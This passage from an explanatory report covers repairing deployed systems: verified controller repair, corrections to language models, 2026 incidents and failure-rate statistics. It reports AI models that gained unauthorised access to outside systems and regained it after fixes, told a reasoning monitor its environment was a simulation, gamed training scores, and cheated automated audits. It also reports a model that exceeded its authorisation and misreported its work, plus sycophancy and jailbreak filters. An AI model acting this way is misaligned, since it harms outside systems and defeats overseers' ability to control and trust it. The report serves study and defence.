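| Docking2D: dock a spacecraft while obeying a speed limit that falls as it gets closer | One of 3 controllers broke the limit in 24% of runs from the chosen region | All 3 controllers certified | 15, 23 and 65 minutes |
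| Car2D: steer around two obstacles | No failures in 1,000 runs, but verification failed | The one controller certified | 42 seconds |

Kresse and colleagues also compared ReachECO directly with retraining on the cruise-control benchmark. They retrained the same controllers on the failing states and 100,000 safe examples of the original behavior. The retrained controllers passed verification after about 25 seconds, but retraining had changed the action in 97% of states, against 8% for ReachECO, and the average change was nine times as large. Retraining a conventional neural network, which was safer to begin with, took about half an hour and changed the action in 48% of states, with an average change no larger than ReachECO's.

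Retraining without the losing set did worse. Kresse and colleagues trained a conventional controller further with a reward for keeping its distance, but none of five attempts produced a collision-free version, and in some attempts general performance also fell sharply. ReachECO certified all five of its controllers using only the definition of a collision and full braking as the one alternative action.

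Having the losing set in advance saves a lot of time. On a smaller version of the cruise-control problem, ReachECO took an average of 163 seconds when it did not record lost states, 29 seconds when it learned them during the search, and 3 seconds when it had the whole set from the start.

In the docking problem, a controller's state space has about 650 million cells. ReachECO changed 3,309 of them in the worst controller, five in another and none in the third, which needed only a proof. In Car2D it changed 39 cells, some of which the car almost never entered in simulation. Those changes may have removed rare failures that 1,000 runs missed, or they may have corrected dangers that exist only in the verifier's cautious estimates. Even if the changes were unnecessary, altering only 39 cells has little downside.

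### Barrier certificates

A controller can also need repair because its surroundings have changed. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) start with a controller already proved safe and place a new obstacle in its way. They have in mind machines such as mining and inspection robots, whose surroundings are largely stable but occasionally change in lasting ways.

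The original proof is a barrier certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state x. If the controller π chooses the action and f gives the state that follows, B has to meet three conditions for some constant λ between 0 and 1:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. B(f(x, π(x))) − λB(x) ≤ 0 for every state that is not unsafe.

B is zero or negative wherever the system can start and positive in every unsafe state, and no step can raise it from zero or below to above zero. The third condition prevents such a step because if B(x) is zero or negative, so is λB(x), and the next value of B cannot exceed λB(x). The three conditions rule out every path into an unsafe state, so nobody has to simulate the system.

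For example, a cart on a straight track starts between positions 0 and 3, everything from 8 upwards is unsafe, and at each step the controller moves the cart from x to (x + 5)/2, halfway towards position 5. The function B(x) = x − 6, with λ = ½, is a barrier certificate because B is at most −3 at the start and at least 2 in the unsafe area, and the left side of the third condition equals −½ everywhere. Then somebody leaves a crate between 4.4 and 4.6, which makes those positions unsafe too. The second condition no longer holds, since B(4.5) is −1.5, and a cart that starts at 3 moves to 4 and then to 4.5, where the crate is.

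### Repair around a new obstacle

Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. By default, the box extends past the obstacle by twice the obstacle's width on each side, so for the crate it runs from 4.0 to 5.0. Inside this repair region, they need a new local certificate, which must be at most zero wherever the system can enter the region, be positive on the obstacle, and meet the third condition with its own constant λ′.

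The repair has up to three stages, each changing more than the one before. The certificate is a neural network of the form B(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the earlier layers and w contains the weights of the last one. The first stage keeps the controller and the earlier layers fixed, which makes each condition a linear inequality in w, so linear programming can be used to search for a w that satisfies them all. Because the region contains infinitely many states, the conditions are checked on a grid of points, with a safety margin to cover the states between them. If some violation remains, the second stage adjusts the controller inside the region to reduce it, and solves the linear program again after each adjustment. If that takes too long, the third stage retrains both the controller and the certificate, but only inside the region.

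Finally, the two certificates have to fit together at the border. They may use different scales, so Lv and colleagues multiply the new one by a positive factor α and check two inequalities:

- On entry: α × (highest B_new just inside) ≤ λ × (lowest B just outside)
- On exit: (highest B just outside) ≤ αλ′ × (lowest B_new just inside)

The entry and exit conditions extend the third condition to steps that cross the region's border. Suppose λ and λ′ are both ½, B is never below −3 just before entry, and B_new is at most −0.5 just after entry. Then α must be at least 3. If B_new can be as low as −0.8 just before exit, α = 3 requires B to be at most −1.2 just after exit. A larger α makes the entry condition easier to meet and the exit condition harder, so a repair that works inside the region can still fail at its border.

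Lv and colleagues tested the method on four small control problems and added five obstacles to each, one after another. All 20 repairs succeeded.

| Problem | First obstacle, local repair | First obstacle, full retraining | Each later obstacle, local repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 1,516 s | 14 to 15 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 1,310 s | 11 to 54 s |
| Mountain Car (climb a hill with a weak engine) | 322 s | 1,114 s | 28 to 29 s |
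| Pendulum | 932 s | No result within 2 hours | 83 to 86 s |

Full retraining of the controller and certificate produced no verified result within two hours for any of the later obstacles. Lv and colleagues report that a repair takes tens of seconds on average and is 17.3 times faster than retraining where retraining succeeds. The 20 repairs took 99 seconds on average, but half of them finished within about 29 seconds and the slowest took more than 15 minutes. The 17.3 figure is an average over the only three cases in which retraining succeeded, where repair was 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster. Retraining failed in the other 17 cases, which is a more important result than the speedup.

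After five obstacles, the repaired controllers scored 16.2% lower on task performance than the original ones. Some loss is unavoidable because going around a crate takes longer than following a clear track.

The size of the repair region matters a lot. When Lv and colleagues shrank the region to 60% of its default size, repair failed on all four problems, presumably because the controller had too little room to get around the obstacle. When they enlarged it to 140%, the first stage was no longer enough for any of the problems, and the pendulum needed more than 14 minutes of local retraining. They recommend starting with a small region and enlarging it if the repair fails.

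Over 200 runs of each problem with one, two or three obstacles, the repaired controllers succeeded in every run. Controllers protected by a shield did too, except with three obstacles on B1 and B2, where they succeeded in 97% and 99% of runs. The shield also takes time in every run, while the repair is done only once. With one obstacle, the shield took 1,403 seconds over 200 pendulum runs, or about 7 seconds a run, so a repair that takes 932 seconds saves time overall after about 133 runs. On the other three problems, it does so after roughly 50 to 110 runs. A shield is the better choice if the obstacle will soon be removed. The system also needs some protection during the repair, because 15 minutes is far too long for a machine already heading towards the obstacle.

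### From benchmarks to streets

Neither method is close to repairing the driving software of a robotaxi. The most obvious obstacle is the size of the system. The cruise-control problem has two variables, gap and closing speed, and the controller divides each into about 80 intervals, giving about 6,400 cells. Ten variables at the same resolution would give about 10¹⁹. ReachECO examines only the cells the system can reach, which reduces the work, but a camera image has millions of values. Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the most important challenge ahead. The grid in Lv and colleagues' method grows in the same way.

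Both methods also require a model of how the system moves. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead never changes speed, and the following car can brake at about ten times the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car can do. With realistic brakes and a lead car that may stop suddenly, the losing set would be much larger, and the controller would have to brake in a larger share of ordinary traffic. A proof based on the optimistic numbers would be valid for the model but would not apply to a real car. The calculation can also be wrong even when the model is correct. Kresse and colleagues derived their bounds on the motion between steps with the help of generative AI and then checked them. Lv and colleagues' certificates cover only the state at each step, so a cart that jumps from 4.2 to 4.8 would satisfy them even though it had gone through the crate.

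Engineers also have to specify the unsafe region correctly. This is easy for a collision between two cars, but much harder for a flooded lane, where the danger depends on the water's depth, or for a freeway closure marked with a few cones. If engineers don't include the gap between two cones in the unsafe region, a certified controller may drive through it.

Finally, both methods assume that the machine knows where it is and where the obstacles are. Lv and colleagues treat perception errors as a separate problem, and suggest enlarging the unsafe region when engineers know how large the errors can be. This works for a sensor that is accurate to within 20 centimetres, but it would not have helped the Cruise car in San Francisco, whose software placed a pedestrian beside the car when she was in front of it. A proof that the car never drives into an occupied space would not have protected her,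 because it would have relied on that wrong position.

These methods are more likely to be useful first where their assumptions nearly hold, such as in a mine with surveyed tunnels, a fenced warehouse or a spacecraft approaching a dock. In a road vehicle, engineers might apply them to a small learned component that controls the distance to the car ahead after other software has measured it. If the measurement is at fault, they would still have to retrain the network that produces it and then check for negative flips.

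## How are language models corrected after release?

ReachECO requires a list of every unsafe state of a cruise control, but nobody can write such a list for a chatbot. Companies therefore correct language models without proof that the correction works, and rely on tests and user feedback to find out whether it did. Their advantage over a car company is that a commercial model usually runs on the provider's own servers, where a change can reach every user within hours.

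The provider can make several kinds of change, listed here roughly from quickest and shallowest to slowest and deepest. The times are rough estimates.

| Change | Time to take effect | What it changes | What it leaves in place | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions in the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The text the model receives before each conversation | The weights, and any tendency that training produced | Unrelated conversations, which receive the same text |
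| Input or output filter | Hours to days | Which requests reach the model, or which outputs leave it | The weights, so the failure returns when something gets past the filter | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Rollback | About a day | The whole model, which returns to an earlier version | Any fault the earlier version already had | Improvements made since then |
| Further training | Days to weeks, including tests | Potentially every weight | Failures that the training examples don't cover | Abilities that nobody tests afterwards |
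| Direct editing of weights | Minutes to compute, longer to test | A small, chosen set of weights | Related knowledge stored elsewhere in the network | Neighbouring facts and, after many edits, general ability |
| New model | Months | Everything | Faults in data and training methods that the developer reuses | Cases the old model handled correctly |

OpenAI used two of these changes within three days in April 2025.

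### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. It finished the release the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

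The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

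To see how this can happen, suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Training favours the honest answer as long as approval counts for less than half as much as the main signal. If three separate changes raise the weight of approval from zero by 0.2 each, the honest answer stays ahead after any two of them, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 11.4 to 11. These numbers are invented for illustration.

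Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The trial was also a poor check for it, since people who enjoy flattery will approve of a model that flatters them. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

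By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm within hours. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The old version was back about four days after the update had reached everyone.

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, according to VentureBeat (2025). The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May, it published a fuller account of how several changes had combined. OpenAI could roll back the model without that diagnosis because the trouble had started with a release and the previous version still worked.

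OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain updates early, and publish known limitations with each update.

The promise to act on testers' unease is the most useful of these, but also the hardest to keep. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 20% of good ones. An update that makes testers uneasy then has a 17% chance of being bad, so a manager who cancels every such update will usually cancel a good one. It makes more sense to hold the release for a few days and write a test for whatever bothers the testers.

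### Filters built from a few examples

A rollback doesn't help when the old version has the same weakness. This is often true of jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model give help it was trained to refuse. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and concentrate on blocking each new kind quickly.

One method of correcting a released model starts with a single successful attack. A language model writes about 1,000 variants of it, in the same style but with different harmful requests. Engineers use these variants and ordinary requests to train a filter that checks each input before the main model receives it. They then set the filter's threshold so that the system refuses ordinary requests about as often as before.

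Peng and colleagues tested this against six kinds of attack on three models. After the filter had trained on one example of each kind, new attacks of the same kinds succeeded 99.6% less often. Altered versions, meant to imitate attackers who adapt, succeeded 93.6% less often. In the combined tests, 12% of attacks still succeeded when the filter had no variants, compared with about 1.3% when it had all 1,000. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly. A simpler filter that looked for patterns in the text did well on repeated attacks but much worse on altered ones.

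Peng and colleagues recognised that this approach suits failures that each do little harm. A filter that learns from the first successful attack cannot prevent that attack, and someone has to notice the attack before it has been repeated many times.

Later filters rely less on examples from real attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained filters on artificial examples that a model had generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. To cover a new danger, engineers can rewrite the rules and generate new examples. In an automated test, the filters raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. They also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic, and running the system with them took 23.7% more computing.

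Even a small rate of wrong refusals affects many people. If a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 1,000 attacks a day, a filter that stops about 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks almost 0.4% of harmless requests will stop 950 attacks and block almost 40,000 harmless requests. The provider may accept this from a filter for questions about biological weapons, but probably not from one for mild rudeness.

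By 2026 developers were also filtering agents' actions. After several of its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic built a filter that checks an agent's actions for attempts to leave the test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the filter blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

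Anthropic later replayed the incidents and found that its new live filters caught the behavior reliably. The cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three main incidents, and the filters in its coding product would have blocked two of them. A separate monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the most serious case. The model had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. Catching a new failure will be harder for the filters, because Anthropic already knew what they were supposed to find in this test.

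### Editing the weights

Researchers can also change a chosen set of weights directly, without any further training. The best-known method comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat one layer of the network as a matrix W that converts a key k, a list of numbers representing a subject such as a company, into a value, which represents what the model will recall about it. To make the key k* produce a new value v*, they replace W with

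W + (v* − Wk*)·uᵀ / (uᵀk*), where u = C⁻¹k*

The formula uses C, a summary of which keys are common in ordinary text, to keep the change small for those keys. Without C, the calculation is the same as the smallest correction to the braking controller at the start of this report, and it has the same kind of side effect. The edit also shifts the value for any other key k by uᵀk / uᵀk* times the correction. If that ratio is 0.1 for a rival company, the rival's value shifts by a tenth of the correction. One such shift may do no harm, but the shifts from thousands of edits can add up.

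An edit can also be too narrow. If engineers edit a model to correct the city where it places a company's headquarters, the model may give the new city when asked directly but still name the old city's country in a longer answer.

Two papers from 2025 give different impressions of how well editing works. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues restrict each edit to directions that leave a sample of existing knowledge unchanged, which considerably improved several earlier methods over long series of edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues tested editing methods under more realistic conditions and found that they succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 96.8% in the usual tests, which supplied parts of the correct answer while the model was writing. In the realistic tests, the methods also failed badly after only 1,000 successive edits.

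Editing is better suited to correcting a wrong fact than a habit like sycophancy, which affects answers on every subject. It may still work on some habits, such as refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open models depended largely on a single direction in the network's internal activity. Strengthening that direction makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, but can also make it refuse harmless ones. In recent experiments, AI agents combined this kind of editing with ordinary safety training to reduce jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention weight editing among their corrections for the incidents of 2025 and 2026.

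### Automated researchers

Those agents were part of the largest recent test of whether AI can take over the work of correcting AI models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the task of reducing ten failures in small open models:

- sycophancy
- compliance with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing
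- seeking power it does not need
- deception
- hallucination, meaning claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on one failure at a time for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and applied it to the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the new model on three to five public tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

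share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The program also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

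The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in almost every case, to longer conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke the failure. Anthropic, where Chen and Kirchner work, reports that the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the failures, no human method that passed the check on general performance achieved any improvement.

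The comparison favours the agents because the researchers each submitted one idea and never saw its results, whereas the agents could try about 150 methods and improve them after each test. Choosing the best of so many scores also exaggerates the result, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores had random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers 20%, but the human figure averages six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

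Chen and colleagues recommend that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the results. An agent costs roughly $4 an hour and a researcher $150, which supports this division. Agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours searching for training data to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Its best set of about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the gap, while Anthropic's full safety training closed 72% in the released model. The trial covered only the same ten failures, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing its score on the same kind of audit that produced the final figures.

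### A failure nobody has measured

An automated researcher needs a test to improve against, but a failure that people first see in use usually doesn't have one. Chen and colleagues list this as a problem for future work. They suggest, but have not built, a tool that would turn a few records of a new failure into a realistic test.

The time saved therefore depends on whether a test exists. Suppose a company needs 30 days to correct a failure: 3 to notice it, 10 to build a test, 10 to find a training method and 7 to check and release the new version. If agents find the method in 2 days, the total falls to 22. If the company also has a suitable test already, the total falls to 12. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 did not cover sycophancy, so faster training research would have helped little that weekend. A company with the same failure today could start training against public tests immediately,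 though a rollback would still be quicker.

A new test can also be wrong without anyone noticing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated safety research may produce convincing results that contain serious errors, leaving developers confident in a model that is still unsafe. They worry mainly about work that people find hard to judge. Chen and colleagues consider their task safer because fixed tests decide whether a method works. This defence is reasonable for the ten failures they studied but weaker for a new failure, because someone must first judge whether the test captures what went wrong.

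The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance. A monitor found these cases afterwards, and none of the reported methods came from them. Chen and colleagues warn that a future agent might try harder to hide such behavior.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had also gained access to outside systems during tests. In both cases the harm occurred before public release, but the companies had to correct the models in the same ways they would correct a released product.

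| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outside systems | Mainly 10–13 July | Four incidents, the earliest in January |
| Company discovers it | 19 July, linked to Hugging Face on 20 July | Three in July, the fourth in August |
| Company makes it public | 21 July | 30 July for the first three |
| Pause | Two weeks for training of the latest models meant for release, longer for other work | Several weeks for higher-risk training |
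| Resumption | In stages, with the largest planned run still on hold on 26 August | Most training by 31 August, with some still paused |

OpenAI could have acted earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a related breakdown on 5 July did not know how serious the problem was. Their staff repaired the affected service and resumed tests, but by 8 July the agents had regained access. The staff had changed the model's environment without correcting its tendency to look for ways around restrictions.

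Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused many of its research programs until it could check each one.

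Afterwards, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise its surroundings in such a test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT. So OpenAI already had a shallow correction that would probably have prevented much of the harm, but had not applied it to internal tests. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It had improved the monitors with knowledge of the incident, however, so they may be less likely to catch the next one.

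OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Knight Capital had no similar rule for disconnecting its router.

Anthropic had made deeper corrections earlier in the year. In February it noticed during training that a new model was learning to game its scores, so it discarded three days of training and resumed from a version saved before the habit appeared. It also changed the training tasks, which would probably have taught the model the same habit again. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It suspects that remaining flaws in the tasks contributed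 to the incidents disclosed in July.

Newer models have improved, but not enough. Anthropic reports that in a simulated version of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later models did so about 30% of the time. It could not identify a single root cause. It found some evidence that additional safety training helped, but without a clear diagnosis it is hard to say what would lower the 30% rate, or whether the models would behave the same way outside a simulation.

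Anthropic's search for past failures was also slow. It first examined about 141,000 records but left out some it should have included, so the January incident remained unknown until August. A second search of about 481 million records found no other cases as serious.

### Pausing again, and shelving a model

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI used its own agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems and repaired those they found. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI now bars internet access while training these models.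 In late October, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

The corrections OpenAI described for those 11 days were mostly to the environments in which it trains its models. They were sensible and much quicker than changing a model's behavior, but they will not protect a customer who gives a similar model access to real accounts.

OpenAI had planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) reported that the company had dropped the model because it failed to meet the company's safety standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (*OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot*, The Blaze, 2026). She also criticised how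 it reported its work to users.

According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), the developers designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had followed more safety restrictions than the model before it, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on some measures. A new model can therefore undo part of an earlier correction, especially when training also rewards persistence.

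With GPT-4o, OpenAI had overruled its testers and then took four days to restore the old version. This time it withheld the model because of its behavior, as it had promised to do in 2025, and no customer had to switch back. OpenAI may still train the model's base further. Any successor built on that base will need the same tests of whether it stays within its authority and reports honestly, including in situations its new training did not cover.

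## How can a repair be shown to work?

A company that announces a successful repair may be making any of three separate claims: that the system now handles the incident that prompted the repair, that failures of this kind have become rarer, or that nothing else has become worse. Suppose a delivery robot rolled off a kerb because its software classified a shadow as a ramp. Engineers change the software, and the robot stops in a replay of the recording. It may still roll off when the shadow falls from the other side, and it may now stop at real ramps and block people in wheelchairs. Engineers can check the recorded incident in an afternoon. Showing that such falls have become rarer takes weeks or months of operation, and nobody can test everything else the robot does.

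### What each kind of test can show

In a replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new software and see what it does. This works well until the new version acts differently from the old one. If it brakes a second earlier, the rest of the recording no longer applies, because the cameras would have been somewhere else and other drivers might have reacted. A replay can show that the new version makes the right first decision in a known incident, but not always how the incident would have ended. Engineers can also replay thousands of hours of ordinary driving and look at every point where the two versions disagree, which is an easy way to find regressions.

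A simulator generates what happens after the versions diverge, and engineers can use it to vary the incident by moving the bus, adding rain or hiding a pedestrian. Engineers who simulate mostly difficult cases will find more faults, but they cannot calculate a failure rate per mile from the results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warned in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that tests predict a failure rate only if their cases are statistically representative of real use.

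Computers have since made very long simulated tests practical. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that the weak point then becomes the test equipment, including the "oracle", which decides whether each result was correct. If the oracle counts a car as stopped when it is creeping past a school bus at 2 miles per hour, a million successful runs are weak evidence that the repair works.

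On a closed course, engineers can test real brakes and sensors on a wet road, with a dummy in place of a child. These tests reveal errors in the simulator's physics, but a track rarely allows more than a few hundred runs, and the staff know what is about to happen.

A trial on part of the fleet is the only one of these tests that includes real traffic in its real proportions. If the company picks the updated cars at random, it can also compare them with the others on the same days, in the same weather. Suppose half the fleet has the update and the next five failures all involve cars without it. If the update had no effect, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. But the trial exposes the public to any new fault, and a small trial misses rare faults. If 5% of a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week gets the update, those cars cover 100,000 miles a week. A new fault that causes a failure every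 10,000 miles would cause about ten failures in the first week, but the first failure from a fault that causes one every 5 million miles would take almost a year, on average.

A formal proof can cover every case within its assumptions, including cases nobody would think to test. But the proved result may not hold in practice if the proof relies on a wrong model of the world, as the repairs of learned controllers showed. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993 and added that proofs can contain errors. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false, so it was hard to say how much confidence a proof deserved.

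### The rule of three

If a system fails at an average rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n quiet miles, set this chance to 5%. Then rn = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is

r = 3/n

By the rule of three, if a failure does not occur in n miles or test runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. To show at this confidence level that a failure occurs less than once in 5 million miles, a fleet needs 15 million miles without one, or 7.5 weeks at 2 million miles a week. If one failure occurs along the way, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and the fleet needs roughly 24 million miles, or 12 weeks. On a test track, 30 runs without a failure still leave an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate per run.

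A short period without failures is weak evidence that a repair worked. Suppose the old fault caused an average of one failure per 5 million miles, and the fleet drives 4 million miles in two weeks. If the repair did nothing, the expected number of failures in those two weeks is 0.8, and the chance of seeing none is exp(−0.8), or about 45%.

Engineers usually have some other evidence that the repair works, such as a successful replay. Suppose they give it an 80% chance of having removed the fault completely and a 20% chance of having changed nothing. Two weeks without a failure raise the 80% to about 90%, and 7.5 weeks raise it to about 99%. If they had started at only 20%, the same 7.5 weeks would raise it to about 83%. Good diagnosis and testing before release therefore greatly shorten the wait afterwards.

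Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior beliefs about it should give it a 50% chance of running that long again before it fails. After 15 million miles without a failure, such an observer should therefore expect even odds of a failure within the next 15 million. Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with equipment such as flight controls, for which regulators wanted less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer who relied on testing alone would need a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of another billion.

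*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of calculation to autonomous vehicles. Road crashes were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. A fleet of autonomous vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

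Measuring a failure rate takes even longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet must have about 96 failures before its rate can be estimated to within 20%, which for road deaths means driving 8.8 billion miles. For a fault that causes one failure in 5 million miles, 96 failures would take 480 million miles, or more than four and a half years at 2 million miles a week. A responsible company would not leave such a fault in place that long just to measure it precisely.

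When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars, which had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves from 2009 to 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. At 2 million miles a week, a fleet would cover 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years. Fleets can now collect evidence about deaths that seemed out of reach in 2016. They can still do so only after release, which was Kalra and Paddock's main point.

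A good overall record doesn't show that a particular repair worked. Waymo claimed that its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and that nobody had been injured when its cars passed stopped school buses. If so, those violations didn't affect the injury statistics, and the statistics can't be used to tell whether a repair stopped them.

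Engineers still disagree about whether to use such statistics for software. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini described some practitioners who consider failure probabilities for design faults infeasible and "a dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Others had used the 1993 paper to defend certifying aircraft software without any numbers, since nobody could demonstrate the required ones. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups, because even a dispute about which development practices are safer is about how often the resulting systems fail. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar tension in IEC 61508, an international safety standard that highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical systems but elsewhere recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability that way.

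*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues for treating confidence in a claim as formally as the claim itself. Confidence matters because the remaining doubt can account for most of the risk. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that a system fails once in 5 million miles, but think there is a 5% chance that they have misunderstood the fault and the true rate is once in 100,000 miles. The average rate is then about 0.7 failures per million miles, more than three times the rate they are 95% sure of.

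### Why miles can mislead

The rule of three assumes that every mile carries about the same risk. For many faults, almost all the risk comes from one situation, so the number of times the system encounters it matters more than the distance driven. In its December 2025 letter to Waymo, NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week in term time, and the old software illegally passes one of them. To show that the rate has fallen below one in 1,000, the company needs 3,000 encounters without a violation, which would take three school weeks. If it releases the repair in late June, 7.5 weeks and 15 million miles without a violation might include only a few buses with their stop arms out. The mileage would make the repair look successful, although it had hardly been tested. Waymo's statement that it has received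 no citations since March 2026 has this problem because it omits the number of encounters.

Counting encounters can also speed up a test, since a company can send cars with trained drivers along school bus routes and collect as many encounters in days as the rest of the fleet would in weeks. But the encounters need to be varied, because a car that has stopped correctly behind 3,000 buses on straight roads may still fail at a junction. The incident that led to NHTSA's investigation began when a Waymo car approached the bus from a side street.

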